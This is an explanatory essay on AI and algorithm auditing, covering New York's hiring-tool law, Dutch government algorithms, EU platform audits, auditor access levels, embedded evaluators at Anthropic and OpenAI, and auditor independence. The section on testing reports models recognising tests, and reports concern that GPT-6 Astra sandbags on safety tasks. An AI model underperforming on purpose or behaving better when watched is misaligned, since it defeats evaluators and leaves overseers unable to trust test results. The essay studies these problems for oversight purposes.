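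The clearest effect on employers so far is that some stopped using AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some did so even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Dropping the tools may protect some applicants, but it doesn't make the tools fairer, and nobody has shown that the people who now do the screening are less biased.

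### Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines the Dutch central government's spending and performance. The government had no set of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the Court (2021) wrote one in consultation with many government organisations. The requirements cover ethics, privacy, the security of the computer systems, the model and its data, and responsibility for the algorithm.

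The Netherlands Court of Audit then applied the framework to nine algorithms. Some did simple jobs, such as sending traffic fines to the right address, while others partly automated decisions, for example on housing benefits. Only three met the basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

An auditor who writes the criteria and then applies them can be accused of arranging the result. The Court reduced this risk by publishing the framework the year before and using it for all nine algorithms. It also consulted organisations that it might later audit, and these might have asked for easy requirements. Six algorithms still failed, which suggests that the requirements were not very easy. Unlike New York's law, the framework gave the government a minimum standard that an algorithm can fail to meet.

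One agency, the Social Insurance Bank, stopped using an algorithm for assessing applications for personal budgets. The Court warned that withdrawing an algorithm also has risks, because civil servants then do more work by hand and receive fewer warnings of possible misuse.

In 2024 the Court surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported that they were using or had used 433 AI systems, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024). DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that 120 systems were in regular use and that the organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half of the 433. Only 5% appeared in the official register of algorithms. The Court relied on what organisations reported and did not test each system, so these figures are not comparable with the six failures out of nine. They do suggest that risk assessment had not become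 routine two years after the first audit.

### Large online platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Many of the duties the auditor checks concern algorithms, such as those that recommend or remove posts. Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of these audits.

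*From regulation to reality*, a Compact article by KPMG staff, counts 18 of the 19 overall opinions as adverse or qualified, meaning that the auditor either found the platform non-compliant or approved it only with exceptions. But Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 reports and found that auditors were much more lenient about Articles 34 and 35. These articles require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to fundamental rights, civic debate and public health.

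The auditors read these duties in very different ways:

| Audit | Treatment of the duties on systemic risk |
|---|---|
| Most platforms, 2024 | The auditor checked that a documented process existed, and usually gave a positive conclusion, sometimes with comments |
| AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, 2024 | The auditor declined to give an opinion, because the European Commission was investigating |
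| X, 2024 (FTI Consulting) | The auditor criticised gaps in the risk assessment itself and gave negative conclusions, although the Commission was investigating |
| X, 2025 (BDO) | The auditor gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating |

The law contains no benchmark for an adequate risk assessment, so most auditors avoided judging whether the platforms' assessments were adequate. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact". Auditors could have examined the year's new features and said which ones needed an assessment, but in at least three cases they instead advised the platform to write a clearer policy on when to do one. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some audit reports disclose benchmarks that the platforms themselves had defined.

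FTI went further with X, formerly Twitter, and criticized how it had assessed its policy of leaving some borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X had presented the policy to FTI purely as a way to reduce risk. FTI objected that it can also create risk, because more of these posts stay up, and that X should have assessed both effects. FTI also found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms affect the risks.

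The accounting firms that declined to give opinions were following guidance from their industry group, the European Contact Group. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The stated reason has some force, since auditors should not give an opinion on inadequate evidence. But an auditor can still have enough evidence during an investigation, as FTI did when it reached a conclusion from X's own documents. If every auditor followed the guidance, readers would get no independent opinion on the duties the Commission suspects a platform of breaching.

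Auditors had much less trouble with a narrower duty, which requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments. Nearly all of them concluded that their clients had done so. FTI was again the exception, because it could not verify that X had kept the documents or even produced them.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round. The DSA permits companies to change auditors, and some other EU rules require them to do so to protect independence, but BDO could be expected to withhold the opinions that FTI had given.

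The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. This is weak evidence that the audits work, because the Commission opened the investigation behind the fine in 2023, before the first audit, and must base its fines on its own findings. Its investigation of X's systemic risk duties was still open when it issued the fine.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round of audits, which examined 21 platforms and two search engines. Duties on content moderation received the most negative opinions. KPMG also found that, much as in the first year, many platforms struggled with their terms and conditions, their systems for reporting illegal content and their transparency reports. These duties are relatively concrete, and auditors had been willing to criticise platforms on them, but the problems remained after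 a year of recommendations.

### When audits lead to change

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed audits by academics, journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some led to the accountability they were meant to produce. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), which summarises the review, notes that audits outside academia often end in sanctions or changes. One example is the UK data protection regulator's fine on TikTok for misusing children's data.

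Regulators would probably do well in such a comparison because they can impose penalties themselves. They may also publicise inquiries that end in a fine more often than those that end without action, which would make their success rate look higher than it is. A fine also doesn't show that the system improved afterwards.

Buolamwini and Gebru had no power to punish anyone, but they put pressure on three competitors by naming them, scoring each on the same test and describing a fault that the companies could fix with a new version. New York's law creates much less of this pressure. The city keeps no central list of audits, so a job applicant can't easily compare employers, and an employer with a bad result can leave it unpublished with little risk. The DSA makes platforms publish their auditors' criticisms, but X could reject them and choose another auditor. These cases are too few, and differ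 in too many ways, to show which feature made the difference.

Better evidence would require auditors to repeat the same measurement on the same system, as Raji and Buolamwini did. New York's yearly audits could in principle provide this, but only 13 of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023 were followed by another in 2024, and some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period. The reports also lacked version numbers or other details showing whether the tool had changed. If a ratio rose from 0.7 to 0.9, a reader could not tell whether the vendor had improved the tool, different people had applied, or the employer had switched to another version.

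## How much must an auditor be able to see?

An auditor usually needs less access to find a fault than to rule one out. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the outputs of three commercial gender-classification programs to show that they often misclassified darker-skinned women. If the programs had done well, the results would have been weak evidence about how they handled other photographs and no evidence about how the companies had trained them. Companies that commission an audit generally hope for a favourable conclusion, which usually requires more access.

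### From outputs to internal decisions

The examples in the table concern a bank's loan model and a chatbot built on a general language model. The rows are not in a strict order, since a company may hand over documents but keep the model's parameters secret.

| What the auditor can see | A question this can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Does the loan model treat two applications differently when only the applicant's sex differs? | Would it go wrong on an application nobody tried? |
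| A richer interface, with probabilities, written reasoning and filters the auditor can switch off | Does the chatbot refuse a dangerous request because of its training or because of a filter? | Has training removed the dangerous ability or only suppressed it? |
| The model's internals | Can a little further training bring the ability back? | Did the developer train the model on the test questions? |
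| Training data and documents | Are the test questions in the training data? | Do staff follow the procedures in the documents? |
| Staff and records of decisions | Did managers release the model against their own testers' advice? | Did anyone hide a system from the auditor? |

An auditor who sees only outputs learns only about the inputs that someone tried. Suppose a dishonest programmer has changed the bank's software so that it approves any application with one particular eight-digit reference number. An auditor who sends in 10,000 applications with random numbers has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including that number. An auditor who can read the code is much more likely to notice the exception.

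An auditor learns more from each test if the interface shows more than the model's final answer. If the bank asks a language model for a yes or no, two applicants may both get a no, but the model may give that answer a probability of 51% for one and 99% for the other. A small change in wording could easily reverse the 51% result. The auditor may also be able to read the model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends also testing versions without safeguards, because these show how bad the results could be if the safeguards failed.

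Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on black-box access in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside checks of the most capable models relied mainly on such access. Casper and colleagues argued that it makes it hard for auditors to generalise from the cases they have tried or to find the cause of a failure. An auditor with the model's parameters can calculate, rather than guess, which change to a request would most increase the chance of a harmful answer. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further). If the model again gives instructions for making a poison after a short round of fine-tuning, the developer's safety training had suppressed the ability without removing it.

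No existing method lets an auditor work out everything a large model might do from its billions of parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore also asked for "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, data and the results of internal tests.

Documents can let an auditor check a developer's reasoning, which would be impossible by testing the model alone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, agreed with this conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not establish it. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had also seen non-public material, including a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review,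 according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

Internal documents can also show how much a public statement leaves out. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement was consistent with this estimate but gave readers little idea of how close it was to the threshold.

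Some risks arise before a model is finished, or in the procedures around it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that safety also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use. Its example is a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose well before the model was finished, so Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo evaluates models and wants embedded access itself, so it has an interest in the argument.

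### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, which make the most capable general models. The levels differ in how much the auditor can see and how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Interface to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Most of the company's own statements |
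| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, samples of logs and training data, safety documents, interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and decisions | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
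| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company complies, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks | That nobody has a wholly new method of evasion |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It can miss abilities that take special skill to bring out, and it provides little information about the company's other systems. Brundage and colleagues accept that people in some other fields would not call such a light check an audit. They still propose it as the baseline for frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

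At AAL-2, the auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but bases the conclusion mainly on direct evidence. For example, a company might run ten tests of whether its model helps with cyberattacks and report the eight with good results. An AAL-1 auditor would probably see only those eight, but an AAL-2 auditor could find the other two in the logs, ask staff why the report left them out, and rerun some of the ten. The AAL-2 auditor also checks that the audited model is the one customers use.

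Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because an undetected mistake there could do the most harm. They suggest, as an illustration, that this group could include companies that have recently produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect secrets. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain.

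The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor who assesses one part correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion about the whole, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". For example, a public chatbot may have excellent safeguards while staff use a version without them. Thieves who steal a model's parameters can also run it without any of the filters the auditor tested.

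### What the top levels still lack

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The main thing missing is a reliable way to show that a company has hidden nothing important. One candidate is compute accounting, which tracks what a company's chips were used for. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and an auditor examines 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. If the logs account for 8.7 million, the remaining 300,000 could run 10,000 chips for 30 days. The auditor can then rule out only larger hidden runs on those chips.

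This calculation depends on the logs, which a dishonest company could falsify, and on the list of chips, which might omit some that the company rents elsewhere. AAL-3 would need cryptographic records that tie a model to the training that produced it. AAL-4 would also need logs that reveal tampering, and chips that can prove which software they are running. Auditors would have to take some chips apart to check that nobody had altered them. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, provided large investments began soon.

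The AALs also do not supply the missing criteria. An AAL-2 auditor can confirm that a developer followed its release rule, but if the rule is lax, the developer could follow it and still release a dangerous model.

Full access is often much easier to provide for ordinary decision systems. A simple loan model may have only a few dozen parameters, which fit on one page, and a bank can let an auditor rerun it on past applications in a day. The obstacle is more often legal or contractual. A bank that bought the model may have no right to show anyone its internals unless the purchase contract allows it.

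### Reasons for limiting access, and remedies

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from auditors. A competitor could use details of a training method, and the same auditor may work for several competitors. Anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy the whole product. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Training data and users' conversations may contain personal information that privacy law protects.

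Auditors can also be a weak point in security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information but regards both incidents as near-misses.

Several safeguards let an auditor use sensitive information without taking it away. The auditor can work at the company's offices on monitored computers. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms", isolated environments where a small team studies confidential files. The team takes no part in decisions where it could exploit what it learned. A company can also divide an audit, so that the people who inspect the training data never see the security plans.

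A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run the auditor's questions on the company's model and show each side only the agreed results. The auditor never sees the model's parameters, and the company never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model to pass. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

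Cryptographic methods can prove that a model is the one the auditor tested, though not that the auditor tested it well. A developer can give the auditor a hash, a short string calculated from the model's file. Any change to the file changes the string, so the auditor can later check whether the file is the same, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that a particular answer came from that model without revealing its parameters, but producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

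Redaction protects a company's secrets when the auditor publishes. It can also hide bad news, so a fair redaction rule limits what the company may remove and lets the auditor say how the removals affect the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the unredacted report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

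### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company did so because it cannot publish safety information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff members received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

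METR published its first major results in November, after eleven weeks of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on tests, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, but said the true rate could plausibly be 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

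Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose that the redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

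Deeper access can therefore leave the public with a smaller share of the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic redact anything or block publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal.

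Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from evaluators' opaque judgements, because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. This objection is much stronger for estimates of risk, where other experts need the evidence to find mistakes, than for factual claims on which competent auditors should agree, such as whether a company followed its release rule. But publishing everything would expose real secrets, so private access is probably still better than none. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of that disagreement only because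 METR had access and could publish.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Each has access only to what its task requires.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm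 something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from employees' careless remarks, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that interviews are best at producing.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will not be paid by OpenAI. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declines. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Apollo considers internal use one of the main sources of danger. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management, will receive the full findings.

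METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements. Its work is closer to consulting than to an audit, although it will also publish some findings.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable, and researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the programme far weaker than the promise. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, which might prevent a definite finding. An inconclusive report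 would then be evidence about Apollo's access, not about the safety of OpenAI's models.

### When a system behaves differently under test

All testing relies on a system behaving the same way under test as it does in use. This is a safe assumption for a simple loan model, which gives the same application the same score whoever sends it. It is less safe for the most capable general models, which can sometimes recognize a test from the wording or setting of a task.

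A model might also do worse work on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The news site Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is "very worried" that the company's model GPT-6 Astra does this on safety-related tasks it dislikes. Williams's remark is not a measurement, so it does not show how the model behaves in an audit. But if Williams is right, a model's score can depend on what the task appears to be for.

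Transformer also quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, where the company writes that if the model covertly performed below its ability, "we would likely be unable to catch it". An outside auditor with less access than OpenAI would probably do no better.

Such behaviour undermines the rule for tests without a failure. If an auditor runs 3,000 tests of a chatbot and sees no failures, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.1% for the failure rate. But if the model recognises 2,700 of them as tests and behaves better in those, only the other 300 are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 1%. The auditor usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, so they can't correct the figure.

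Deeper access reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An auditor can examine logs of real use, read the chain of thought for signs that the model has noticed the test, or fine-tune the model to see whether its performance jumps. Tests that reveal a dangerous ability are still good evidence, because a model that breaks into a computer during a test can do so. A failure to break in is weaker evidence. An auditor who sees a model fail 300 hacking tasks should report that it failed them under the stated conditions and not conclude from this alone that it cannot hack.

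## Who is qualified and independent enough to audit?

Few organisations are both qualified and independent enough to audit AI systems. An audit requires testing the system and turning the client's evidence into a conclusion that others can rely on, and most auditors are much better at one than the other. The client also usually chooses and pays the auditor, so even a competent auditor has a reason to be lenient.

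### Testing and assurance

An auditor with expertise in only machine learning or only assurance could miss something important. Suppose a bank gives its auditors a file of 5,000 past loans and reports that its model predicted 91% of them correctly. A machine-learning specialist would notice that the file leaves out everyone the bank refused, so the figure is no evidence about wrongful refusals. An assurance practitioner would ask who put the file together and check it against the bank's original records. If the bank's staff had quietly dropped 300 loans that the model got wrong, the model's real accuracy would be about 86%.

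Technical testing includes choosing representative cases, attacking safeguards and recognising when a good score has another explanation, such as leaked test questions. Assurance practice includes agreeing the scope, testing the company's controls, documenting the work so that another auditor can check it, and stating a conclusion no more strongly than the evidence allows. Desai makes a similar distinction and adds that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

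| Type of auditor | Usual strength | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Weighing evidence, testing controls, established independence rules | Fewer people who can test a model |
| Certification bodies | Regular checks of how an organisation manages its AI | Can issue a certificate without testing the model |
| Specialist testers, such as METR and Apollo Research | Testing the most capable models | Few staff, no common professional rules, dependence on developers for access |
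| Academics | New methods and open publication | Limited access, and seldom the time to repeat an audit every year |
| Campaigners and journalists | Freedom to choose their targets, contact with the people affected | Usually see only a system's outputs |
| State institutes and audit offices | Public funding and sometimes legal powers | Expertise varies widely |

The accounting firms that audited online platforms mostly avoided judging the platforms' risk assessments, while METR had the technical knowledge to find gaps in Anthropic's. Among public bodies, the Netherlands Court of Audit could write and apply its own framework, but New York City's enforcement department lacked expertise in AI.

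Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini made the first broad survey of the field in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They listed 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work, collected 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading practitioners. They found that audits were poorly defined, and their recommendations included formal evaluation of auditors and possibly accreditation. The list probably overstated the number of working auditors, because it included some who only did related work. Similarly, according to British government figures from 2024, 524 companies sold AI assurance in the UK, but only 84 specialised in it.

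A firm that lacks one of the two skills can hire or contract people who have it. This is harder for the most capable models, because few outsiders have tested them in depth. METR, for example, already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an accounting firm might struggle to find experts without ties to the auditee. Even well-qualified auditors would be limited by immature methods. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

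### How auditors lose their independence

An auditor paid by the company it audits can have a financial incentive to be lenient, even if the company never asks for leniency. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one client and hopes to keep that client for nine more years, for a total of $1.8 million. If an adverse report makes losing the client 30 percentage points more likely, the auditor's expected loss from writing it is $540,000. Banning higher fees for favourable results would not change this loss, because it comes from losing future contracts.

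Selling advice to the auditee makes the problem worse. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. An auditor that has given advice may also have to judge its own work. Goodfire, for example, would be a poor choice to audit the safety improvements it is helping OpenAI make.

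A company can also look for a lenient auditor. Suppose any one auditor would pass a weak hiring tool only 30% of the time. If the employer consults five auditors who judge independently, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The public would see only the favourable report. X's replacement of FTI with BDO was at least public, because EU law requires platforms to publish their audits. Shopping around also hurts careful auditors. A working auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

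Staff who move between auditors and the developers they audit create a less obvious conflict of interest. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who used to work there may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues or an old project. But former employees know where problems are likely to be, and a total ban on hiring them would exclude many of the best people in a small field.

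Auditors who take no money can still depend on a developer for access. METR, for example, needed Anthropic's permission to work there. An evaluator known mainly for its inside access has a lot to lose if a developer withdraws it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to such evaluations will create meaningful oversight. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is evidence that the pressure hasn't silenced it, though nobody outside can tell whether it has softened what METR says.

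### Possible remedies

Auditors paid by the company they audit have a conflict of interest, and the most direct remedy is to let someone else choose them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent checks found that 59% did.

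The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most. Pollution can also be measured again by a second technician, but many claims about AI safety can't be checked this way, so repeat visits would do less to deter false reports about them.

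Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho reviewed auditing in finance, health and environmental regulation in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). They concluded that requiring audits is unlikely to make AI companies accountable unless lawmakers also design the surrounding institutions well, including how auditors get access and who oversees the auditors. For frontier AI, a state could charge developers a levy and assign auditors at random from an approved list. But with only three or four qualified organisations on the list, random assignment would add little, and each organisation would soon know the secrets of several competitors.

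Cooling-off periods restrict movement between auditors and the companies they audit. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. The Act also bars auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, such as designing their financial information systems. Such rules are easy to check because contracts and employment dates are documented. They are less effective when an auditor is influenced by the hope of a future job at the company.

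In accreditation, a recognised body checks an auditing organisation's competence and procedures, as with certifiers under ISO/IEC 42006. This can exclude firms with no relevant skills. But the accrediting body needs a standard to check the auditor against, and no standard for AI performance tests is widely accepted. The client can also still choose the most lenient accredited firm.

An oversight board goes further by inspecting finished audits and punishing bad ones. The American accounting profession largely supervised itself until 2002, when Congress responded to Enron's collapse by giving the job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms, and if they do, they will need inspectors too. The PCAOB found that auditors had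 gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the company audits it reviewed in 2023. The rate for all audits is probably lower because inspectors choose some audits for their higher risk, but these failures occurred despite two decades of detailed standards and regular inspections.

Auditors who work without a company's invitation need legal protection more than they need rules about fees. Many websites' terms of use forbid fake accounts, which researchers use to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court held that breaking such terms for this purpose would not violate the main federal anti-hacking law. The company can still close the researchers' accounts. Shayne Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that AI developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. A voluntary promise would help academics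 and journalists, but the developer would probably still decide what counts as good faith.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The accord uses "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.

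The accord on superintelligence commits each company to four layers of checks on its frontier models. The company must control risks such as cyberattacks during training and use, and an internal team must check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement. Finally, each company must partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

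Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that require accredited assessors. The criticism is still correct on the main point, because "auditor or evaluator" could cover both an accounting firm that spends a year on a company's controls and a small laboratory that spends six weeks on one kind of test.

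The phrase "operating as intended" is also a weakness, because the company decides what it intends. For example, a filter designed to block half of all dangerous requests operates as intended if it blocks half. The auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing them.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the signatories have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Companies may therefore choose their auditors before deciding what the auditors will check, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

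The industry may write the missing rules. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the administration's AI task force, may allow companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could act faster than Congress and would have the technical knowledge. It would also resemble the arrangement that American accounting abandoned in 2002, but the rules would be written by the companies under audit rather than by the auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

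### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) requires certain developers to hire a third party to audit them every year. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

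The audit checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as an AI-run cyberattack.

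Much of what the auditor checks therefore comes from the developer's own framework. The Act lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, but it sets no thresholds. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that can break into a typical company's network, and another promises to withhold only models that could shut down a power grid. The second developer could release a model that the first would have to withhold, and still receive a clean audit.

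Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". US accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their rules for auditing financial accounts, and they have separate standards for examining other subjects. These can guide an auditor in planning the work, documenting it and wording a conclusion. They contain no method for testing whether a frontier model's safeguards hold, and no other set of rules for that task is generally accepted. The auditor must also report whether the developer has "substantially complied", but the audit provisions do not specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance. An auditor who interviewed staff for a few weeks could therefore report the same conclusion, in the same words, as one who reran the developer's tests.

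The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. This lets an accounting firm qualify by bringing in specialists. But it favours firms that already have this experience, which could keep the market small.

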